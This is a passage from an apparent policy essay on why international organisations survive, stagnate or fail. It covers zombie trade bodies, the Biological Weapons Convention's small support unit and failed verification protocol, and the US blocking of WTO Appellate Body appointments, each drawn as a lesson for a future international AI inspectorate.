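For each year, Gray classed an organisation as dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* left it out or listed it as inactive. To count as alive, it had to meet at least once a year and make some progress on its mandate. Gray measured progress by comparing the members' trade with the amount predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and shared borders, languages and colonial history. If members met but traded less than predicted, Gray classed the organisation as a zombie.

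This is an indirect test, since bad ports might reduce members' trade and other agreements might increase it, whatever the secretariat does. It also misses useful work in other fields. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade, but after 1990 it became known for effective peacekeeping. But Gray's scores agree closely with three earlier sets of ratings by other researchers, and the main results held up when Gray allowed for work outside the original mandate. The 38% is therefore a reasonable but rough estimate for trade bodies.

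Gray's codes change from year to year, and the 38% appears to be a share of all the yearly observations together, so it is not the chance that a new organisation will wither. *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations* (Reinsberg, 2024) used Gray's data and found that 35 of 43 regional organisations had been zombies in at least one year. Some organisations recover. For example, the Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take over its presidency, but met in full again in 2012 after the Arab Spring.

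Gray also found that organisations whose members had armed disputes with one another were less likely to be dead and, in two of the three versions of the model, more likely to be zombies. Gray suggests that hostile states may found organisations to prevent fighting and then let them fall into disuse. An AI inspectorate shared by the United States and China could also fall into disuse but keep meeting because neither side wants the blame for closing it.

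### Staff, money and the founders' choices

Gray attributes these differences to the quality and independence of the staff. No dataset covers staff quality at the 70 secretariats, so Gray estimated it from the hardship pay that the US State Department sets for each headquarters city, on the assumption that able people avoid posts in dangerous or uncomfortable cities. Gray scored independence from 0, for organisations with no common institutions, to 5, for those whose own institutions make the main decisions. Organisations in less attractive cities were more often zombies, and more independent organisations were more often alive.

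The evidence is stronger for location than for independence, which had no statistically significant effect in the model that only distinguished zombies from all other organisations. There are also exceptions, such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which counts as alive even though its independence score is 1 and the hardship premium for its headquarters in Jakarta is 25%.

The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM shows how the effect could work. Its founders put the secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, to honour the country's prime minister, when Guyana was fairly prosperous. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the region, and Georgetown suffered from violent crime. A consultants' report found that young staff stayed only long enough to improve their CVs, while many senior staff were past retirement age. The choice of location was a harmless political gesture at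 the time, and the founders could hardly have foreseen that it would become a lasting handicap. No review of the technical design would have caught this form of lock-in.

Debre and Dijkstra used a different method and reached a similar conclusion about staff. They tested whether secretariat size, institutional strength and the flexibility of the founding treaty affected an organisation's risk of dying. They controlled for wars between members, economic decline, democracy, competing organisations and divergent preferences. Only secretariat size had a consistent effect. In the main model, organisations with more than 50 staff had a risk of death almost 90% lower than smaller ones. Only four of these larger organisations in the sample had died.

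A large staff may help an organisation survive because it can broker compromises, find new tasks and lobby for money. When the United States cut off funding to the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for larger contributions from other donors and kept working. Judged by staff size, a body like the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, which has only a few staff, is in the high-risk group.

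But states also fund what they already value, which could explain both the large staff and the long life. Debre and Dijkstra leave open which explanation is right. They also had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. If the literature gave no sign of a large staff, they coded the organisation as small, which may have wrongly put obscure failed organisations in the small group. They checked older yearbooks and found that few organisations had crossed the 50-staff line, so shrinkage just before failure probably doesn't explain the result.

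Even if the effect is real, it is mixed news for founders. Debre and Dijkstra warn that survival is a poor guide to whether an organisation solves the problem it was created for. An AI inspectorate with 60 employees would be more likely to last until its monitoring tools arrived, but if they never did, its staff would have a strong incentive to invent new tasks to keep it open.

### Do flexible treaties last longer?

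Collingridge advised choosing arrangements that are easy to correct, and the political scientist Barbara Koremenos makes a related case for treaties. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that don't know at first how the gains from an agreement will be divided, but learn from experience. In the model, the greater this uncertainty, the more reason states have to limit the agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate. Random variation in outcomes weakens that reason, because it makes it harder for states to learn how the agreement divides the gains.

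The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas, which also determined votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African states with fast-growing production wanted room to expand. They were able to agree because the treaty had a limited term and would then be renegotiated. Countries that lead in AI and countries that expect to catch up would disagree in a similar way over limits on computing power.

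Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, then tested the idea on a random sample of agreements in four fields. States used fixed terms more often when uncertainty was high and less often when they were burdensome. This finding supports the account of why states choose fixed terms, but it doesn't show that agreements with them survive longer. In 2016, Koremenos argued that states are less likely to break agreements designed to accommodate uncertainty.

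Debre and Dijkstra expected the same of organisations but did not find it. They recorded whether each founding treaty allowed withdrawal, whether it provided for amendment or an end date, whether its mandate was loosely worded, and whether members could decide by majority vote. Neither a combined score nor any of the first three features on its own had a significant effect on whether an organisation died or was replaced.

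That does not prove that flexibility makes no difference, because the estimate in the main model is compatible with flexible treaties cutting the risk of death by about 60% or more than tripling it. About three quarters of the treaties had amendment or withdrawal clauses, leaving few others for comparison. The coding also treats very different clauses alike. A rule that every member must accept an amendment would count as flexible, and so would the procedure that lets parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer tighten agreed limits without a new round of ratification.

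Organisations that used majority voting had a higher risk of death in their first years than those with a consensus rule, but a lower risk after about a decade. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that stable voting coalitions may take time to form. A new AI body might therefore gain little from majority voting while its tools are unfinished, but more later, when it has to update its rules.

Koremenos's work also differs from Debre and Dijkstra's in that it studies agreements rather than organisations. A state can break its promises while the organisation goes on meeting, or keep them after the secretariat closes. Koremenos is therefore the better guide to a standby agreement. Debre and Dijkstra's null result applies more directly to an inspectorate, where the staff may matter more than the text of the agreement.

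Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that states reopen investment treaties when they learn new information about the legal and political consequences. Parties to an AI agreement whose monitors don't yet exist would have no such information. A review every five years would teach them little, so it would make more sense to hold the review when the monitors are tested.

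*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examined withdrawals from 532 organisations since 1909 and found that they did not, on average, raise the risk of an organisation's death. The departure of a founding member did raise it. The departure of an economically powerful member was associated with survival, often because the organisation reformed or the state came back. Drafters may worry that an easy exit will destroy a young organisation, and the last two findings conflict in the case that matters most, because the United States and China would be both founders and economic powers in an AI agreement.

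### Do existing bodies block new ones?

The crowding-out hypothesis is that an organisation will struggle if others already do similar work. Reinsberg tested this on the same kind of global dataset, with 534 organisations. He recorded which of nine fields (such as security or health) each one worked in and which of eight tasks (such as monitoring or setting standards) it performed. He then calculated how similar its fields and tasks were, on average, to those of organisations that already existed.

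Organisations with more overlap at founding were more likely to survive. Reinsberg's predicted chance of survival rose from about 58% for those with the least overlap to 90% for those with the most. The relationship held only for overlap with organisations that shared member states, and only where many of the shared members were among nine powerful states (the G7 countries, China and Russia).

Reinsberg's explanation is forum-shopping, in which a state takes each issue to the organisation most likely to give it the result it wants. Powerful states have enough diplomats to work in several organisations at once, so they have a reason to keep them all going. The evidence fits this account but is indirect, because the data show which organisations lasted, not where states took their disputes. Reinsberg also warns that the tests do not establish causation. Among the regional trade organisations,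 at least, overlap was associated with a greater chance of being a zombie where fewer powerful states were involved.

This weakens the idea that a field has room for only one body. An early AI inspectorate would not necessarily stop governments from founding a second, and the two might help each other survive. But the dataset cannot be used to test the central claim that early bodies crowd out better ones. It contains only organisations that states founded, so it would not include a better body if governments dropped plans for it because an older one already existed.

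Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues that the first organisation in a field can secure the money and experts, and write the standards that later ones must follow. That may explain why so many technical bodies from the nineteenth century still exist, although their usefulness would explain it too.

Forum-shopping also suggests that if organisations last because they suit powerful states, some of the survivors may be captured. None of these studies measured capture. Gray's independence score comes closest, but it records the powers a secretariat has in practice, not whom its decisions favour. A secretariat with strong powers could use them for one member's benefit. Researchers can look for biased rulings in a handful of bodies, but none of these studies did so for hundreds.

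### The missing date

The datasets record each organisation's founding date, members, field and fate, but not the year its inspectors first had a working instrument. So no one can use them to compare the survival of bodies founded before their tools existed with that of bodies that waited.

The indirect evidence is thin. The long-lived technical organisations are poor models for building a body before its tools exist, because people were already sending telegrams and letters when governments agreed on common rules for them. A closer case is a computing organisation, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. Of the four large organisations in Debre and Dijkstra's sample that closed, it is the only one whose end did not follow a major upheaval such as a world war or the end of the Cold War. It closed despite its large staff because its field was changing rapidly and it faced competition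 from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, an older and broader organisation that outlasted it.

By contrast, governments already knew how to cut tariffs and simplify customs forms when they founded the trade bodies Gray studied. Those bodies were still zombies more than a third of the time. If an AI inspectorate became a zombie, that alone would not prove that its founders had acted too soon.

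## The Biological Weapons Convention and its small support unit

Case histories can supply the date missing from the datasets, because they show whether a body's founders had a working method when they began. The Biological Weapons Convention has two founding dates to check. Governments agreed the treaty in 1972 without creating an organisation to support it. In 2006 they added a three-person office, the Implementation Support Unit, which still has only four regular posts.

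### A quick treaty with no inspectors

In 1968, Britain proposed negotiating a separate ban on biological weapons because talks on banning them together with chemical weapons were making no progress. The United States renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union stopped insisting on a joint ban in 1971. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons, and it now has 189 members, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025).

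Members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. A member that suspects another of cheating can raise the matter with that country or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. There are no routine inspections. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so it could have blocked any inquiry into its own conduct. It spent much of the two decades after signing the convention building a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

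The ban has held up much better than the arrangements for enforcing it. The drafters prohibited every biological agent or toxin, rather than a list of germs, unless its holder has a permitted purpose, such as making vaccines, and keeps only the types and quantities that purpose requires. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), from the analyst Richard Guthrie's daily reports on the treaty's meetings, explains that the wording covers even pathogens nobody has discovered yet. In August 2026 the chair of the current talks mentioned reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature, to which the 1972 text already applies.

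This supports writing some rules early. A rule about purposes can still apply after the technology changes, while the computing limit in the imagined AI agreement might not. But purposes are harder to check than quantities, which helps explain why negotiators have struggled to add inspections to this ban.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

Members first tried openness, agreeing in 1986 to send each other yearly reports on matters such as laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, which spent the rest of the decade negotiating a legally binding protocol. By 2001 the draft would have required members to declare relevant facilities, receive visitors at some of them, and admit investigators if another member alleged a violation. A new organisation would have run the system.

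The United States rejected the draft that July. It argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose secrets from its biodefence programme and its drug companies. The first objection is about immature tools, since a government can grow a dangerous germ from a tiny sample, in equipment that also makes vaccines, and then sterilise the equipment. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive, even if they missed some of it. No one has tested either view by running the system.

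The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so Washington's objection ended the whole negotiation (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting*, 2025). Several delegations wanted to carry on, and Guthrie thinks they could have done so under a different rule. He is probably right, but the protocol would then have lacked the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry, just as the cluster munitions treaty lacks the main military powers.

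Nobody formally closed the Ad Hoc Group. When members set up a new group for talks in 2022, they stated that it did not replace the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats this disclaimer for a further group that it proposes. The Ad Hoc Group is therefore a hollow body, with a valid mandate and no meetings since 2001. It did little to crowd out its successors, because members could get around its mandate with a one-sentence disclaimer. The failure of its talks did more harm, because members kept verification off the main agenda for the next two decades.

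### What four people can do

The treaty's members meet about every five years to reassess it, and their 2006 review conference created the support unit. The unit opened in 2007 with three staff in the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office, but the treaty's members pay for it. It organises meetings, helps governments carry out the treaty, encourages more countries to join, collects members' yearly reports, and runs a database that matches requests for assistance with offers. It has no power to inspect laboratories or judge whether members are complying.

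The unit can continue only if all the treaty's member states agree. Review conferences renewed its mandate in 2011, 2016 and 2022. The last of these added a fourth post, but only for 2023 to 2027. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officers from the unit, so a donor may be paying for the fifth.

The unit's funding has been as uncertain as its mandate. By 2017, so many members were behind on their dues that the unit could not be sure of renewing its staff's contracts. In 2018, members created a Working Capital Fund, a reserve to cover gaps until late payments arrive. *End of the first week* (CBW Events, 2024) reports that the fund eased the problem but did not solve it.

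Chemical weapons inspectors have far more money and staff. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025) has a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, which covers 210 inspections at industrial sites. Its secretariat has roughly 500 staff, over 100 times as many as the biological unit's four posts. If each of those four posts costs €250,000 a year with pension and allowances, which is only a guess, the unit's payroll in 2026 is €1 million, and the OPCW's budget is about 80 times as large.

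Members of the chemical treaty pay late too. When they approved the 2026 budget, 32 of them were in arrears, and the treaty's organisation had been drawing on its reserve to cover shortfalls. The reserve's target is €8 million to €9 million, several times the likely yearly cost of the biological unit. Late payment is a nuisance for an organisation of that size, but an office of three or four people can lose much of its staff because of it.

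Small secretariats close more often than large ones, but the convention's support unit has lasted nearly twenty years and does the modest job its members gave it. In 2024 it introduced an online system for members' yearly reports, and the number of members submitting them has reached a record 113, though about two in five still do not report. But the unit is far too small for the task many people assume it has.

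The annual meeting of members is much closer to a hollow body. In December 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva for a three-day meeting. They could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. They set the dates for the next year's meetings and finished on the first day. Russia has objected since 2022 to the way observers may take part, and without agreed rules the members cannot discuss the budget, the unit's annual report or recruitment of new members in any depth. The cause was a dispute over who may speak, not missing tools, and it would have stopped the meeting however old the body was.

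### Four years of talks under a consensus rule

Members of the convention had largely sidelined verification since 2001, according to *What's Next?* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The 2022 review conference returned to the subject by setting up a Working Group on seven topics: international cooperation, scientific developments, transparency, compliance and verification, national laws, help for countries that suffer an attack, and organisation and finance. According to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, members dropped many ambitious proposals that had support from several regions and were still in the draft a day before the conference ended.

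The conference gave the group 60 working days over four years, told it to decide everything by consensus, and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. The group missed that date, and its tenth session, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, will use the last five days. The next review conference, due in 2027, will decide what to do with the group's report.

At the start of the August 2026 session, CBW Events reported in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft and that two, Iran and Russia, had raised objections in recent sessions. Russia wants a consensus requirement for the new bodies that the report would create. At the session's last meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia asked for brackets, which mark disagreement, around a paragraph that Pakistan had helped other delegations negotiate,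 because the text touched on consensus. Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had supported it. A week before the session, ministers from the two countries had agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums, and named this treaty among them.

Part of the dispute is about trade. Many developing countries joined the treaty expecting access to biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses, and some want to be able to challenge a refused export licence. Exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves what might help somebody build a weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transfer controls among the issues still deeply contested after August.

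The United States was also an obstacle. *WG9* (Guthrie, 2026) records that the US opposed letting money from outside the membership, such as the European Union's, into a proposed trust fund for assistance, and that it alone opposed a compromise on choosing experts from all regions. When the Americans and Iranians both asked for more time on a paragraph about transparency, the chair joked that the two had finally agreed on something. Blaming the delay on two countries is therefore slightly unfair, because a consensus rule lets every government hold out for its own priority, and several did.

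### What the draft would add

By the end of the August session, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, compared with about 75% in February. CBW Events reports in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that the support unit circulated this version, the seventh revision, on 27 August. The report is further from completion than the percentage suggests, because each agreed paragraph is provisional until members adopt the whole, and the unresolved text includes the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting, and the trust fund.

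If members adopt the report and the review conference accepts it, the treaty would gain two permanent mechanisms, neither of which would carry out inspections. One would review scientific developments, with a committee of up to 25 experts, and the other would organise international cooperation and assistance. For verification, the report would recommend another working group, which would also decide by consensus and could consider whether the treaty needs its own organisation. In the October 2025 draft, that group would report to the review conference expected in 2032, sixty years after the treaty opened for signature.

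The same draft would have made the unit's fourth post permanent and added three more, for a total of seven. In February 2026 delegations agreed on the paragraph expanding the unit but left the staff numbers blank until they knew its final tasks. Earlier proposals went much further. In 2024 the United States proposed a lean organisation costing about half as much as the chemical weapons organisation, with compulsory visits to biodefence sites and high-security laboratories. Sweden and Italy said they would prefer something more modest. Kazakhstan has proposed several versions of an international agency for biological security.

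The most useful change for a small office may be the sentence in the October draft that would let the unit continue until members decide otherwise. At present it stops unless they renew it. Under a consensus rule, one objector can now end the unit by blocking its renewal, but under the draft nobody could close it alone. Continuing by default would also protect an office that had become useless, however. Delegations have argued over the same choice for the science mechanism, because some want it to need renewal at each review conference. For a body whose tools are still being developed, it would be sensible to continue by default for a fixed number of years, long enough for the tools to mature, and then to require a fresh decision.

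The talks also lost expertise over their four years. Before 2022, several organisations had taught diplomats how scientific advisory bodies work. Guthrie estimated that by February 2026 perhaps a handful of the participants had been through that training, because foreign ministries rotate their staff every few years. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August 2026 that without an agreement the process risked "imploding" and sending members back to where they stood in 2021. The same staff turnover could weaken a standby agreement unless someone were responsible for training each new group of officials.

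Some delegates have already suggested privately that if the talks fail, governments should use another forum, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The existing treaty would then have delayed a better arrangement without preventing it. There is already some evidence of such a delay. In 2024 the UN General Assembly encouraged the Working Group to consider Kazakhstan's proposed agency, which kept the proposal under discussion, but in a group where any one member can block it.

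### Why chemical weapons got inspectors

The British proposal in 1968 created something close to a natural experiment. Negotiators agreed on a short biological weapons treaty within four years, but kept working on chemical weapons until 1993, when they opened a treaty with declarations, routine inspections and a permanent organisation. It entered into force in 1997. On a simple reading, the comparison favours patience, because the chemical weapons treaty came 21 years later and created a much stronger regime.

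However, the two cases differed in more than timing. An army needs chemical agents by the tonne, and factories make them from ingredients that inspectors can count. The chemical treaty also had large declared stockpiles to destroy, so its inspectors had a definite job from the start. Chemical companies supported their treaty and took part in trial inspections, while American drug companies worried that inspectors might learn their trade secrets. Demand for the chemical treaty was also stronger, since Iraq had killed thousands of people with chemical weapons in the 1980s, while many officers in 1969 had doubted that biological weapons had much military use.

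Politics may be the main reason the chemical weapons treaty has inspections and the biological one does not. In 1972 the Soviet Union would not have accepted foreign inspectors at its military sites for any type of weapon. It changed its position in the late 1980s, while negotiators were still working on the chemical treaty. If they had settled for a treaty without inspections in 1972, they might have needed a second negotiation to add them, as the biological side did.

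The biological negotiators did get that second chance. Their protocol talks began in the mid-1990s, after the Cold War and with the new chemical organisation as a model, but they still failed. This weakens the claim that the early date was the main cause, because starting later did not produce biological inspections either. It fits better with the view that germs are harder to monitor than chemicals and that the most powerful member did not want inspections. The early treaty could still be to blame in one way, because the existing ban let a government reject the protocol in 2001 and still say that it opposed biological weapons. Without the 1972 treaty, rejecting the protocol would have meant having no ban, which would have been harder to defend. That effect is plausible, but nobody can measure it.

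The split also did not block the stronger treaty, on chemical weapons. The biological convention obliges its members to keep negotiating on them, and they did. In a joint negotiation, the difficulty of inspecting laboratories might also have held up an agreement on counting tonnes of nerve agent.

### Was any of this premature?

The support unit's small size is poor evidence against building AI coordination bodies before their tools exist. Members created the unit 31 years after the treaty took effect, and it needed nothing more advanced than computers and meeting rooms. Its problems come from members paying late, renewing it for only five years at a time and giving it few tasks. Starting later would not have helped, because governments can underfund and underuse an office even when its tools work.

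The 1972 treaty fits the question better because governments committed themselves before anyone knew how to verify a biological ban. Its thin design has lasted for half a century, although most members now say they want more. That resembles lock-in, but the obstacle to change is unusual. Every member government must consent, and some demand a lot in return. Members have no expensive equipment to scrap and few staff to retrain.

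The need for unanimity comes from the way members run their conferences and from the mandate they wrote in 2022, not from the treaty's text. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect for the members that accept it once a majority has done so. The convention is therefore a more worrying precedent than a treaty with a rigid amendment clause, because later diplomats made unanimity necessary when the drafters had not. A flexible AI agreement would also have to specify how its conferences vote, or a single member could paralyse it, as one did at the World Trade Organization.

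Defenders of the treaty reply that biological weapons have not spread the way many people feared. Guthrie gives the convention a major part of the credit. A clear ban makes it shameful to own such weapons, keeps generals from budgeting for them openly, and gives scientists a reason to refuse to help. If that is right, waiting for verification to work would have meant decades without a ban, and working verification might never have come.

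The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The United States gave up its programme before the treaty existed, which suggests that it did so partly because the weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union ran its largest programme after signing. Because the treaty has no inspections, outsiders know only about the programmes that defectors, accidents or defeated governments have revealed, so compliance may be worse than the record suggests. Inspections do not guarantee compliance either. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, though OPCW investigators could gather evidence and identify its air force as responsible.

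## The collapse of the WTO Appellate Body

For more than twenty years, the World Trade Organization (WTO) had judges who could rule that a member had broken its promises, which the Biological Weapons Convention has never had. Governments created the WTO's Appellate Body in 1995 as a standing court of appeal for trade disputes, and its rulings bound even the largest economies. It stopped work in December 2019 because the United States would not let the other members replace judges whose terms had ended.

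### How one member could empty the bench

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the case, and either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. According to Aceris Law's *WTO Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration (MPIA)* (2025), judges serve four-year terms, renewable once, and three judges hear each case.

The WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all WTO members, adopts a ruling unless every member objects. Adoption is practically automatic because the member that won would have to object too. But the body appoints judges only by consensus, so a formal objection from any member present leaves a seat empty.

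*The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021), a report for the US Congress, traces the WTO's dispute system back to the trade agreement of the 1940s, under which a government that lost a case could block the ruling. The founders of the WTO abolished this veto but kept the consensus rule for choosing judges. Since every judge's current term ends within four years, a member that objects to all appointments can empty the court in that time without amending the treaty or persuading any other government.

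Before 2017, the United States used its veto selectively. Under President Obama it declined to support a second term for the American judge Jennifer Hillman in 2011, opposed a Kenyan nominee in 2014, and blocked the reappointment of the South Korean judge Seung Wha Chang in 2016. WTO members later filled Chang's seat. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. Two of the last three judges finished their terms in December 2019 (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Arbitration in the WTO*, 2020), leaving one on a court that needs three to hear a case. That judge left in November 2020.

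WTO panels still hear disputes, but a government that loses can now block the ruling by appealing. Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal that nobody can hear stays pending indefinitely. The winner then has no binding ruling, and members cannot authorise it to retaliate with tariffs. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". It gives losing governments back the veto they had before 1995.

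### What the United States objects to

The fullest statement of the American case is the *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) by the Office of the United States Trade Representative, which runs the country's trade policy. Several of its complaints concern procedure. The treaty on disputes gives the judges 90 days to decide an appeal, a limit they generally met until 2011 and routinely missed afterward. The judges also let colleagues whose terms had ended finish their cases, reviewed panels' findings of fact, and gave opinions on questions they did not need to answer. They told panels to follow earlier appeal rulings unless there were "cogent reasons" not to, although only WTO members can issue binding interpretations of the agreements.

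USTR's deeper complaint is that the judges invented obligations. The best-known example concerns zeroing, a way of calculating anti-dumping duties, which are tariffs on goods sold abroad below their home price. Suppose a product sells for $100 at home, and the exporter sells one unit abroad for $90 and another for $110. On average there is no dumping. An agency that uses zeroing counts the first sale as $10 of dumping and the second as zero, for a dumping margin of 5% on $200 of sales.

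The Appellate Body ruled that the anti-dumping agreement forbids zeroing. American officials reply that the agreement contains no such ban. They also point to a clause that requires panels to accept a national agency's reading of the text if it is one of several permissible readings. The judges concluded that the text allowed only one reading.

Hart and Murrill also report the replies of the court's defenders, who say that it was short of resources, that the agreements are often vague, and that interpreting a treaty always involves choices. All the living former judges wrote in 2016 that a member's disagreement with a ruling does not show that the court exceeded its mandate.

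The complaint about deadlines has the strongest basis in the treaty's text, which allows no exceptions to the 90 days. But it is a weak reason for closing a court, and each refused appointment left fewer judges to share the work. On precedent, the defenders have the better practical argument, since governments and companies need to know that similar cases will end the same way. The American objection still has some force, because a national parliament can pass a new law when it dislikes a court's reading of the old one, while WTO members work by consensus and have rarely agreed on new rules.

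USTR also says that the errors favoured "non-market economies" such as China, which comes close to an accusation of capture, but the evidence for capture is thin. Hart and Murrill note that USTR objected to the judges' conduct even in several cases that the United States won, and that other governments shared some of its concerns. This suggests that the dispute was more about how the judges worked than about whom they favoured. The Obama administration's refusal to reappoint Chang was a clearer threat to impartiality. The administration cited "abstract discussions" in his opinions, so later judges had reason to think that their own second terms depended on what they wrote.

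### Four administrations, one position

US complaints about the Appellate Body have continued through several changes of president. In October 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that restated the 90-day limit and declared that rulings do not create precedent. The United States did not accept it. President Biden's officials continued the block from 2021, saying that the United States had raised its concerns for more than 16 years. In 2023 they circulated a paper on dispute settlement that contained no proposals, according to *TIMELINE* (2026), Trade β Blog's chronology of the WTO's reform talks.

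President Trump's second administration has gone further. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), American diplomats argue that limits on the judges protect US sovereignty, because the country should not face rules that Congress has not approved. They add that members should first reflect on whether a reformed system is possible. Complaints only about slow judges or long opinions would have left room to negotiate, but the current objection seems to be to binding rulings by outsiders, which is hard to resolve with better drafting.

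### Appeals that nobody will hear

At almost every regular meeting, Colombia proposes that the WTO start choosing new judges, speaking for a group that now includes 132 of the 166 members. The United States blocked the proposal for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The American delegation said it had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019.

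In February 2026 the United States blocked, for the 95th time, the proposal to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies, and at the same meeting it filed an appeal to that body. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the appeal was against a panel ruling upholding China's complaint about tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law that subsidises clean energy. The ruling cannot take effect because the Appellate Body has no members to hear the appeal.

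Other governments also file appeals that the Appellate Body cannot hear, including some that want it restored. In November 2025, the European Union and Indonesia both appealed a panel ruling on European duties on Indonesian stainless steel, although the EU had repeatedly asked Indonesia to agree to arbitration. When one side can escape a ruling this way, the other has little reason to accept the parts it lost.

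*Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis 2024) catalogues what governments did with panel rulings between 2020 and 2022. Some appealed to the Appellate Body even though it could no longer hear cases, some took their appeal to arbitration, and some gave up the right to appeal. China appealed to the Appellate Body after losing a case about American tariffs on solar panels, while Costa Rica let a ruling on Mexican avocados stand. Pahis also examines whether negotiations with a facilitator, which Thailand and the Philippines tried in a long dispute over cigarettes, could replace an appeal.

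Turkey and the EU had complaints against each other, Turkey about European limits on steel imports and the EU about Turkish rules that favoured locally made medicines. By the end of 2021 both governments had the panels' confidential reports. In March 2022 they agreed to send any appeal in either case to arbitrators, and they linked the choice of arbitrators in one case to the choice in the other. Each had something to lose if the other blocked a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. This is a hopeful result for coordination without a standing court, but it depended on each government having a complaint against the other at the same time, and a small country with one complaint against a large one has nothing comparable to trade.

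Robert Howse, a trade lawyer, thinks people exaggerate the damage. In his 2023 article *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, he argued that governments were still bringing a steady stream of cases and that panels still followed the Appellate Body's past rulings, including some that Washington disliked. Most world trade still ran on the WTO's ordinary tariff rules. Governments had also ignored rulings before 2019, as the EU did for years over hormone-treated beef and bananas.

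Governments now bring fewer cases to the WTO, though. The WTO numbers its disputes in order. The EU's November 2019 complaint about Colombian duties on frozen fries is number 591, and Brazil's current complaint about American tariffs is number 646. Governments therefore started about 24 disputes a year in the WTO's first 25 years and about 8 a year since. The loss of the Appellate Body is probably one cause, but powerful governments can also settle trade quarrels elsewhere. For instance, American diplomats now expect Indonesia to fix its import licences, the subject of an old WTO case, under a bilateral trade agreement the two countries signed in February 2026.

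### A substitute within five months

Some members began work on a replacement almost at once. Ministers announced the plan at Davos on 24 January 2020 and had a text by 27 March. On 30 April, less than five months after the Appellate Body lost its quorum, they notified the WTO of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which took effect that day with 19 members, counting the EU as one.

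They could move this quickly because Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO's treaty on disputes, already allowed any two members to settle a case by arbitration if both agreed. They did not need the consent of the United States. Governments had rarely used the article, and Aceris Law notes that its drafters did not have appeals in mind. But as Pahis points out, it leaves almost all the details to the parties, so they could copy the Appellate Body's procedures.

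This is good evidence for adopting a short, loosely worded clause in advance. The clause was no burden for 25 years and became valuable in a crisis that its drafters had not foreseen. An equally short clause might not work for AI monitoring, because the arbitrators could copy a well-tested method of hearing appeals.

Under the *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020), the two members in a dispute agree at the start that arbitrators will hear any appeal. The agreement takes effect only if the Appellate Body has fewer than three judges on the day the panel gives the parties its final report. This makes it a standby agreement in the strict sense, with an unusually good condition, because the number of judges is easy to verify. A condition such as "when the monitors are reliable" would be much easier to dispute.

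The members keep a pool of ten arbitrators, and three of them hear each appeal. They have 90 days to decide and can ask the parties to shorten the case. They may rule only on questions of law that they need to settle. Their award binds the parties without a vote by the other members. If the losing side does not comply, the winner can seek the same right to retaliate as after an ordinary ruling.

The members choose this pool by consensus too, so a single participant could still obstruct a change. But the arbitrators have no fixed terms, and the existing pool continues until all the participants agree to alter it. The members planned to renew part of the pool periodically, starting after two years, but the arbitrators replaced in 2025 had served since the beginning. The pool remained available throughout. A delay that long would have seriously damaged the Appellate Body, because its seats fall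 vacant automatically.

### Two appeals in six years

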